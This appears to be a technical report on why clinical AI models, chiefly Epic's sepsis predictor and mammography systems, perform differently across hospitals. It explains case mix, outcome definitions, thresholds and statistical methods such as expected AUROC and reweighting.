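Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. The model alerted on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

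Part of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy measured at Michigan comes from how each side defined sepsis, so not all of it can be attributed to the model failing to transfer from one hospital to another. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated their onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one government agencies use, and they ignored scores from after a clinician intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

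Other tests of version 1 are just as hard to compare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cite AUROCs from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the study with the highest AUROC identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and that the study with the lowest counted only scores from before treatment began and found 0.62 when it also counted later scores.

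*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), a research letter by Patrick Lyons and colleagues, covered version 1 of the Epic sepsis model at nine networked hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

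Version 1 had the same coefficients everywhere, so local training cannot explain these differences. Differences between the hospitals' patients are a plausible cause. But the correlation is based on only nine hospitals, and those that treat a lot of cancer are often large teaching hospitals, whose distinctive staffing, laboratories or recording habits could produce much the same correlation.

### Version 2 at four health systems

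In February 2026, Andrew Wong and colleagues published the first large multicentre test of version 2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Each system had fine-tuned the model on data from its own past patients before switching it on.

The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. All four sites used the same outcome label, a research definition called Sepsis-3. A patient counted as having sepsis if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and recorded a worsening of at least two points on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, all within set time limits. The study excluded scores recorded after the patient met this definition. To compare false alarms at the same detection rate, the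 researchers set the score threshold at each site so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic centre for complex referrals | One academic centre for complex referrals | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
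| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

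Chance does not plausibly explain the spread. Michigan's and MetroHealth's AUROCs differ by 0.10, while the 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.01 either side of each AUROC. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model ranked the wrong patient as higher risk 18% of the time at Michigan and 8% of the time at MetroHealth. At 60% sensitivity, it raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth.

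The same score also gives different sensitivity at different hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluations. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of the cases, so a threshold of 25 would catch at most 60%. At the other three sites, a threshold of 25 would catch at least 60%.

The ranking of the sites depends on the measure. Oregon has the second-lowest AUROC but the highest PPV, because sepsis is much more common there than at MetroHealth. The ranking also depends on how long after each alert sepsis is counted. When Wong and colleagues counted sepsis within four hours, staff would have had to assess 24 alerts to find one case at Emory, the fewest of the four sites, and 69 at Michigan. When they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay for the same patients, Emory ranked third, with seven alerts per case, compared with four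 at Oregon and MetroHealth and eight at Michigan.

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst sites also shrank, from 0.19 (0.65 to 0.84) to 0.10. Local fine-tuning may have helped narrow the gap, but version 2 is also a different kind of algorithm, and the study did not test it without fine-tuning.

### Patients, hospitals and software

Wong and colleagues suggest that the differences may be due to where the sepsis began, how complex the patients were, and how quickly the laboratory returned blood counts.

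Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay, and Emory and MetroHealth had more cases that began in the emergency department. Where sepsis begins depends mostly on the patients, but also partly on the hospital, because good infection control prevents some of the cases that develop on the ward.

Michigan and Oregon take complex referrals, so their patients tend to have more illnesses and stay longer. Severe illness makes prediction harder, and a long stay gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm, since the study counted a patient as flagged if any score before sepsis crossed the threshold. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score independently had a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm, a patient with 11 scores would have a 5% chance of at least one, and a patient with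 93 scores would have a 37% chance. A patient's successive scores are closely related, so the real effect is smaller, but long stays still lead to more false alarms. Length of stay partly reflects local habits about when to discharge patients, so some of the difference between sites could be variation in medical practice.

Epic advises that version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count has come back, and hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process one. The study excluded cases in which a patient met the sepsis definition within that hour and had no result.

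Sensitivity therefore differs more between the hospitals than the 60% figure suggests, because that figure leaves out the excluded patients. If they count as undetected, sensitivity is 54% at Emory, 51% at Oregon, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan. That calculation may be slightly harsh, since staff probably recognised many of these patients on arrival without help.

None of the three explanations alone matches the order of the model's performance across the sites. Sepsis was more common at Oregon than at Michigan, yet the model did better at Oregon. Emory had more cases that began in the emergency department than MetroHealth did, and fewer exclusions for late blood counts, yet the model's AUROC was lower at Emory. A combination of factors might fit, but a linear formula with three factors and a constant can generally fit any four results exactly, whether or not the factors affect performance.

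The sites also differed in other ways. A site with poor historical records could have ended up with a worse model after fine-tuning. Michigan's study period ran from November to March and Emory's covered only August and September, so seasonal infections may have played some part.

All four sites used the same rule to define the outcome, but the rule depends on what doctors order. If doctors at one hospital take cultures and start antibiotics at the slightest suspicion, more of their patients will meet the definition, including some who are only mildly ill. Untreated patients never meet it. Differences in medical practice can therefore change the model's measured accuracy even if the patients and the software are identical.

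The alerts could also have influenced the sepsis label, because a doctor who sees one may order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably limited. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch to version 2, and all four sites had already used version 1's alerts.

Each health system contributes one group of patients, one way of working and one fine-tuned model, and these never appear in any other combination. Poor performance at Michigan could come from difficult patients, slow blood counts or a badly tuned model, and the four results would look the same in each case. Finkelstein and colleagues would have faced the same difficulty if no patients had moved. The health systems also shared no patient records, so the researchers couldn't compare similar patients across systems or run the same records through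 every system's model.

### Differences inside one organisation

Studies within a single organisation hold more things constant. In the comparison of sepsis definitions cited above, Sayon Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts system with two large academic hospitals, five community hospitals and two small rural ones. The organisation had trained one model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. The study covered 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024, and no clinician saw the scores.

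The model's performance depended heavily on where in the hospital the patient was. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attributed this to the range of patients. People at risk are fairly easy to pick out in an emergency department, which sees everything from sprained ankles to septic shock, but harder to pick out in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings.

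Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different model in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*. They tested BIAlert, a model approved in Europe as a medical device, on past records from the 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca where its developers had built it. A specialist sepsis team had confirmed each case within hours of detection, so the outcome label relied less on billing or individual doctors' orders than it does in most studies. The AUROC was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on medical wards and 0.857 in critical care. The critical care figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.945.

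Borges-Sa and colleagues also examined the measurements that such models rely on. In the emergency department, 58 of 61 differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with 23 in intensive care. Some of this drop may reflect smaller numbers of patients, which make differences harder to detect. C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation, did not distinguish the two groups in intensive care or on the infectious diseases ward, where many patients without sepsis also have inflammation. Lactate was the only measurement that differed significantly between the two groups in all nine services.

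These differences between wards are about as large as the differences between Wong's four health systems, even though they arise with one model in one organisation. A hospital's overall AUROC therefore depends partly on which of its patients the analyst includes. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that reported the first figure would appear to have a far better model than one that reported the second, even if the two models worked equally well.

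Performance varied much less in some comparisons between sites. Dutta and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the small rural ones, all of which used the same record system and the same locally trained model. This suggests that academic hospitals do not always perform badly, though each figure combines several hospitals and could hide differences between them.

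Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. Over about 205,000 encounters, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the sites. The researchers considered this little variation, and it is roughly half the spread in Wong's study. The Summa test covered only emergency departments in one system and the first 36 hours of each encounter, so it left out most of the differences in wards and lengths of stay that complicate the Epic comparison. Even so, the model misranked 9.4% of pairs of septic and non-septic encounters at the worst site, more than twice the 4.0% at the best.

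### The effect of the definition of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also show how much the outcome label matters by comparing the same scores for the same patients against three definitions of sepsis. The model was trained on Sepsis-3, the usual research definition. SEP-1 is the standard behind American hospitals' mandatory quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition for tracking sepsis across the population. The table gives PPV at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

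| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Changing the definition of sepsis shifted the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth. If one hospital measured its model against SEP-1 and another used the Adult Sepsis Event, they could conclude that one of them had a faulty instance even though both used the same model. The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest PPV under Sepsis-3.

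Requiring every hospital to use the same definition would remove that error, but the choice of definition would still affect how much the hospitals appeared to differ. Under Sepsis-3, the academic hospitals' AUROC was only 0.02 below that of the community hospitals. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, it was 0.05 lower (0.82 versus 0.87), a gap large enough to seem worth investigating.

Two studies can name the same definition and still apply different rules. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, report that small differences in how researchers apply Sepsis-3 can considerably change the results. In the Epic studies, Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both called their outcome Sepsis-3, but Wong's group measured organ failure with SOFA, which uses laboratory results, while Tuttle's used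 a short bedside version that covers only breathing, blood pressure and alertness.

This makes it hard to use Tuttle's study to estimate what fine-tuning achieves, although the study would otherwise suit that purpose best. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without fine-tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals in the Boston area, where Mass General Brigham also has its main hospitals. They found an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the locally trained model at Mass General Brigham. The patients and the outcome labels also differed, so the 0.03 difference may not be due to local training.

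The two studies' results differ far more for individual scores than for whole stays. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 at Tufts and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Differences in method probably explain a good deal of this gap. Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission, took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour, calculated a separate AUROC each time and averaged the results. Starting at two hours excludes sepsis that began earlier, and calculating each hour separately keeps the AUROC from being raised by the fact that high scores and sepsis are both more common early in a stay.

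Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating a model by whole stays makes it look better than it is. In their own analysis by stay, only the highest score in the eight hours before onset counted for a patient with sepsis, so false alarms from earlier in the stay were left out. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The threshold of 25 produced about six false alerts for every true one when counted by stay, compared with 24 when counted by individual score.

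They also simulated a common setting that silences a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which are common in patients who eventually develop sepsis and silence the alert those patients need later. Wong and colleagues found that the same eight-hour rule greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. Two hospitals with identical models could therefore give their staff very different warnings because of a setting that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

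### Mammography systems and X-ray machines

An AI system's performance at different hospitals is in some respects easier to compare for breast screening than for sepsis, because a biopsy establishes the outcome more firmly than a definition of sepsis does. The patients are also more alike, because screening programmes invite mostly healthy women in a fixed age range.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study by Google and British researchers, tested Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service screening services. The system performed well at all five, although they used different machines and different rules for reading the images. Overall it detected 54% of cancers, counting those that appeared up to 39 months later, while the first human reader detected 44%. Specificity was similar, at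 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the reader. But the researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each service from that service's earlier data, so the study doesn't show that a single threshold would have worked at all five.

The researchers then ran the system silently at two of the services, with 12 screening sites between them, and found that the thresholds from the older data were far too low. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. It ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 for individual breasts both before and after deployment. The researchers had set the thresholds on images from around 2016, and by the trial in 2023 and 2024 the services had newer machines and the human readers had become more cautious about recalling women. In the older data, the system had already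 recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

Raising the thresholds lowered the system's recall rate enough at only one of the services. The rate fell to 6.7% there but only to 10.0% at the other, while human readers recalled 4.7% at both. The researchers had aimed to keep the system's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. They could judge the system only by its recall rates, because it takes years to find out which cancers a screening system missed. Those rates varied considerably from week to week as different women came in.

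A Swiss study traced differences in scores more directly to the machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* covers 22,673 mammograms taken on Siemens, GE and Philips machines at six sites in one screening programme. The researchers ran all the images through the same commercial system, ProFound AI, which scores each case from 0 to 100. They first found the best single threshold for the whole programme, 23, and then the best threshold for each machine.

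| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Differences between the women don't explain the low Philips scores. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history, previous breast surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening, the average score was still about 6 on the Philips machine and 16 to 17 on the others. The Swiss researchers suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at iCAD, which makes the system, told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

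Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged across the programme from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly increased the number of cancers detected. They only partly corrected the results on the Philips machine, where the system still missed 8 of the 35 cancers. The researchers say some machines may be unsuitable for the AI altogether. With only 35 cancers, the sensitivity estimate for the Philips machine is imprecise, and it may be slightly optimistic because the study chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

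The Swiss study also can't fully separate the effect of the machine from that of the site, because each site used only one machine at a time. For example, poor patient positioning at the Philips sites could also have lowered the scores. But one site changed machines during the study. Comparing its scores before and after the change would be much like following a patient who moves, since the staff and local population would have stayed largely the same.

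## Statistical theory of how case mix changes measured performance

Two hospitals could have identical software, staff and equipment and still get different results from a clinical AI system, because measured performance depends on the patients as well as the model. Probability theory shows which measures change and when. Statisticians have used it to develop methods for separating the effect of the patients from faults in the model, though each method relies on assumptions that a hospital may find hard to check.

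### Prevalence and positive predictive value

Suppose a hospital scores N patients and a share π of them have the condition. A model with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp will correctly flag Se × π × N patients and wrongly flag (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) × N. PPV is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

In the study of Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems, the Oregon site had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 88% and, after exclusions, a sepsis rate of 6.4%. At those rates, 640 of 10,000 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 384 of them. It would also flag 1,123 of the 9,360 without sepsis, so the PPV would be 384 out of 1,507, or about 25%. At MetroHealth, where only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 108 correct flags and 1,178 false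 ones per 10,000 patients, a PPV of about 8%. Someone who saw only the two PPVs might suspect a fault at MetroHealth, although the model would be separating patients with sepsis from the rest equally well at both sites.

Prevalence can't explain every difference in PPV. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, after exclusions, sepsis rates were 4.1% at Michigan and 3.5% at Emory. Prevalence alone would have given Michigan a slightly higher PPV, but its PPV was 13% and Emory's was 25%. At Emory's prevalence, Michigan's sensitivity (60%) and specificity (83%) would give a PPV of 11%, so equal prevalence would have made the gap slightly wider.

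The same formula is easier to interpret in odds. The odds that a flagged patient has sepsis are the odds before the alert multiplied by the likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp). This ratio was about 3.5 at Michigan (0.60 / 0.17) and 10 at Emory (0.60 / 0.06), so an alert at Emory multiplied the odds of sepsis by nearly three times as much.

In theory, prevalence alone should not affect the likelihood ratio, because sensitivity depends only on patients with the condition and specificity only on patients without it. If a hospital had twice as many septic patients of exactly the same kind, its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would not change. But a hospital with more sepsis rarely has exactly the same kind of septic patients as one with less. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained separate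 figures for the nine hospitals where Lyons and colleagues had tested version 1. The two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the three with the lowest rates, between 4% and 5.2%, had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72. Prevalence alone cannot explain this difference, so the cause is probably something associated with prevalence. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide for studies that cover several hospitals or regions, notes that places with very different rates of a condition may also differ in case mix.

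### How much patients' risks differ

The AUROC depends heavily on how much risk varies between patients. Suppose a model gives each patient a sepsis risk of 5%, 20% or 35%, and these predictions are exactly right at two hospitals. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 develop sepsis.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk | 400 | 100 |
| Patients with a 20% risk | 200 | 800 |
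| Patients with a 35% risk | 400 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 30% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 30% | 67.5% | 91.9% |
| PPV at a threshold of 30% | 35% | 35% |

The AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 200 patients who develop sepsis with each of the 800 who don't, which makes 160,000 pairs. A pair counts as a win if the septic patient has the higher score, and a tie counts as half a win. Hospital A gets 90,800 wins and 50,400 ties, so its AUROC is (90,800 + 25,200) / 160,000, or 0.73. Hospital B gets only 40,925 wins, because both patients have the same score in about two-thirds of its pairs. The model is perfectly calibrated and its alerts are equally trustworthy at both hospitals, but most patients at Hospital B resemble each other, so the model has little to separate them by.

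Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same effect in simulations. Reducing the spread of the predictor by a quarter lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88, even though the predictor's relationship with the outcome was unchanged. They also simulated a population in which patients varied more but the predictor was less closely related to the outcome. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but it would have been 0.96 if the model had still been correct. A hospital that watches for falling AUROCs would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss a real problem in the second.

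The effect also appears in data from real patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a study in which the AUROC of a coronary heart disease model rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. Age is a strong predictor of heart disease, so a group that includes both 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds is much easier to rank by risk than a group of 70-year-olds.

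Specialist hospitals don't always have more uniform patients than other hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. In cancer centres 26% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC in the cancer centres. The sepsis models showed the opposite pattern, so a hospital can't predict from its specialist status alone whether a model's AUROC will be higher or lower there.

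Measured performance also depends on how hard it is to tell patients without the condition from those with it. In the example at the start of the report, the model flagged 80 of 100 patients with sepsis and 180 of 900 without it, which gave a specificity of 80% and a PPV of 31%. Suppose the hospital also starts scoring 900 patients with minor injuries and no sepsis, and the model flags only nine of them. Specificity rises to 89.5%, although the model is no better at recognising sepsis. Staff have nine more false alarms to deal with, and PPV drops slightly to 30%.

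A similar effect may have helped Emory and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues report that the median patient without sepsis stayed about five hours at each of those systems, compared with 17 hours at Michigan and 24 in Oregon. People who go home after five hours are often easy to recognise as not having sepsis, but the study did not measure this, so it is only a plausible explanation.

### Why predicted risks become wrong

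van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the effect of case mix depends on whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. A model that uses age and diabetes to predict a heart attack within ten years works from causes. A diabetes clinic has more high-risk patients than a general practice, but two people with the same characteristics may well have the same risk in either place. If so, calibration holds and the AUROC changes, as it did between Hospitals A and B.

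A model that detects stroke on a brain scan predicts disease from its effects, because the stroke produces the pattern on the scan. A specialist stroke centre sees more strokes, but they may look the same there as anywhere else. If they do, the AUROC stays the same but calibration changes, because the odds of disease for any given scan change in proportion to the odds of disease in the hospital. Suppose such a model gives correct risks where prevalence is 6.4%, and it gives a patient a 20% risk. Where prevalence is 1.8%, the hospital's odds of disease are 0.27 times as high, so the odds for a patient with the same scan fall from 0.25 to 0.067. The true risk is then about 6%, and the model's prediction is more than three times that.

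To test the theory, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 tests of 342 cardiovascular models on new patients. The theory implies that AUROCs should change more for prognostic models, which mostly predict from causes, than for diagnostic ones. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the data contained no measure of calibration, so the half of the theory that concerns calibration remains untested.

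The distinction is also less clear in practice. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, and many diagnostic models include causes such as age. Sepsis models combine factors that make sepsis more likely, such as age and cancer, with findings that can result from it, such as a high lactate level. Neither guarantee therefore applies, and both the AUROC and calibration are likely to vary between hospitals.

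Missing predictors can also spoil calibration. Suppose a model does not account for drugs that suppress the immune system. Among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of sepsis, those on the drugs have a 28% risk and the others 8%. If one in ten of these patients takes the drugs, the average risk is 10% and the model looks well calibrated. At a transplant centre where half of them do, the average is 18%, and nothing in the model's inputs would reveal the difference.

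Differences in measurement create a similar problem. If one hospital's thermometers all read half a degree low, a model based on a simple weighted sum will predict a lower risk for every patient there, which worsens calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model may also perform worse when staff measure its inputs under stricter rules than the developers did, because its weights were fitted to cruder measurements.

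A model can also learn to rely on hospital routine instead of signs of illness. Van Calster and colleagues cite one that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients matched on characteristics such as age, sex and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently a doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance came from information about who gets scanned and on what machine, and the link between that information and fractures could easily differ at another hospital.

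### The AUROC expected from the model's own predictions

One way to separate case mix from model failure is to work out what AUROC a model would have at a hospital if its predictions there were correct. Nieboer and colleagues describe how to do this by simulation:

1. Run the model on the hospital's patients and record each predicted risk.
2. Give each patient an imaginary outcome at random, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the condition in 20% of simulations.
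3. Calculate the AUROC of the predictions against the imaginary outcomes.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and take the average.

van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, derived a formula that makes the simulation unnecessary. For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, it amounts to:

Expected AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

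Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted risks of two different patients, and the sums cover every ordered pair. pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the chance that the first patient has the condition and the second doesn't. cᵢⱼ is 1 if the first patient has the higher predicted risk, a half if the risks are equal, and 0 otherwise.

The difference between the AUROC where the developers built the model and the expected AUROC at the new hospital measures the effect of case mix. Any difference between the expected and observed AUROC at the new hospital suggests that the model fits the new patients worse, or better, than it should. For Hospitals A and B, the formula gives expected AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.58. These match the observed values, so the comparison would correctly show no fault in the model at either hospital.

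Nieboer and colleagues compared observed AUROCs with those expected from case mix for a model that predicted death within six months of a head injury. The model had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other datasets. In one dataset the observed AUROC was 0.68 and the expected AUROC was 0.69, so case mix explained most of the drop. In another the observed AUROC was 0.72, slightly above the trial's 0.71 but below the expected 0.77. A significance test based only on the change in AUROC did not detect a problem in that dataset.

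Case mix often explains only part of a decline in measured performance. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the more uniform patients in the new data raised the median to 0.68, so case mix accounted for a third of the drop.

Small hospitals create a further difficulty, because chance can make their observed AUROCs very high or very low. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, handle this by first correcting the predictions at each hospital k:

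logit(actual risk) = aₖ + bₖ × logit(predicted risk)

The logit of a risk p is ln[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of its odds. The intercept aₖ corrects predictions that are too high or too low overall, and the slope bₖ corrects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. The method assumes that these corrections follow a bell curve across hospitals and pulls each hospital's estimate towards the average, most strongly where there is little data. The corrected predictions then go into the formula for the expected AUROC.

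In simulations of 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, this method reduced the typical error in a hospital's AUROC from 0.047 to 0.028. But it overstated the worst hospital's AUROC by 0.051 on average, nearly as much as the ordinary AUROC's typical chance error of 0.055 there. The method suits a chain that wants an accurate picture of all its hospitals, but it may not suit one that wants to find a single faulty instance, because it makes the worst hospital look more normal.

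A hospital could calculate the expected AUROC as soon as it switched a model on, because the calculation needs no outcome data. It does require probabilities, so a hospital would first have to convert a 0-to-100 alert score into them. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the model's inputs are correct. If a broken data connection made every patient's lactate level look normal, the predictions would bunch together, and the expected and observed AUROC would both fall. The hospital could then mistake the fault for an unusually uniform set of patients. No study appears to have tested how often this happens, but a hospital should check its data connections before it trusts the adjustment.

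### Membership models

A membership model measures how different two groups of patients are. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) combines the patients from the original data with those from a new hospital, then fits a membership model that predicts which group each patient came from, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. If the membership model's AUROC is near 0.5, the groups are almost indistinguishable, and results from the new hospital are little evidence of how the original model performs on different kinds of patients. A high AUROC means the groups differ, so validation at the new hospital is a more demanding test.

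The next step is to measure the original model's AUROC and calibration at the new hospital. The last is to interpret these results given how different the patients are. Debray and colleagues did this with a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg.

| | Original data | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Hospital care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
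| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of the clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Average calibration error (0 is ideal) | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

The average calibration error is the intercept aₖ from the equation above, estimated with the slope fixed at 1. In Study 3 it was 0.64, so the odds of a clot were about 1.9 times what the model predicted, even though Study 3 had the highest AUROC. Debray and colleagues suspected that the model lacked a predictor that mattered in hospital care. They could correct the predictions by adjusting the intercept and slope, without rebuilding the model.

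Study 1 shows that similar patients do not guarantee accurate predictions. The membership model could hardly distinguish the study's patients from the original ones, yet the prediction model's estimates were clearly too high. Two hospitals that look alike on every recorded characteristic may still differ in unrecorded ways.

A membership model can also find differences that don't matter. If one hospital's laboratory rounds its results differently, the model might distinguish the two groups almost perfectly even though the patients are equally ill. A high membership AUROC therefore can't show that case mix caused a drop in performance. The method also needs individual records from both sites, although Debray and colleagues suggest approximations for developers who publish only averages and correlations.

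### Reweighting one hospital's patients

Reweighting estimates how a model would have performed at one hospital if its patients had resembled another's. Hospital B in the example above has too few patients with a 5% or 35% risk to match Hospital A, and too many with a 20% risk. An analyst could weight each Hospital B patient at 5% or 35% by 4 (400 / 100) and each patient at 20% by 0.25 (200 / 800). The weighted AUROC at Hospital B would then be 0.73, the same as at Hospital A, so case mix would account for the whole difference between the two hospitals.

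With dozens of characteristics, there are too many combinations to count like this, so analysts estimate the weights with a membership model. If e(x) is the estimated probability that a patient with characteristics x comes from the target hospital, the weight is:

w(x) = e(x) / [1 − e(x)]

When the two groups differ in size, the analyst multiplies every weight by the same constant, which has no effect on the AUROC.

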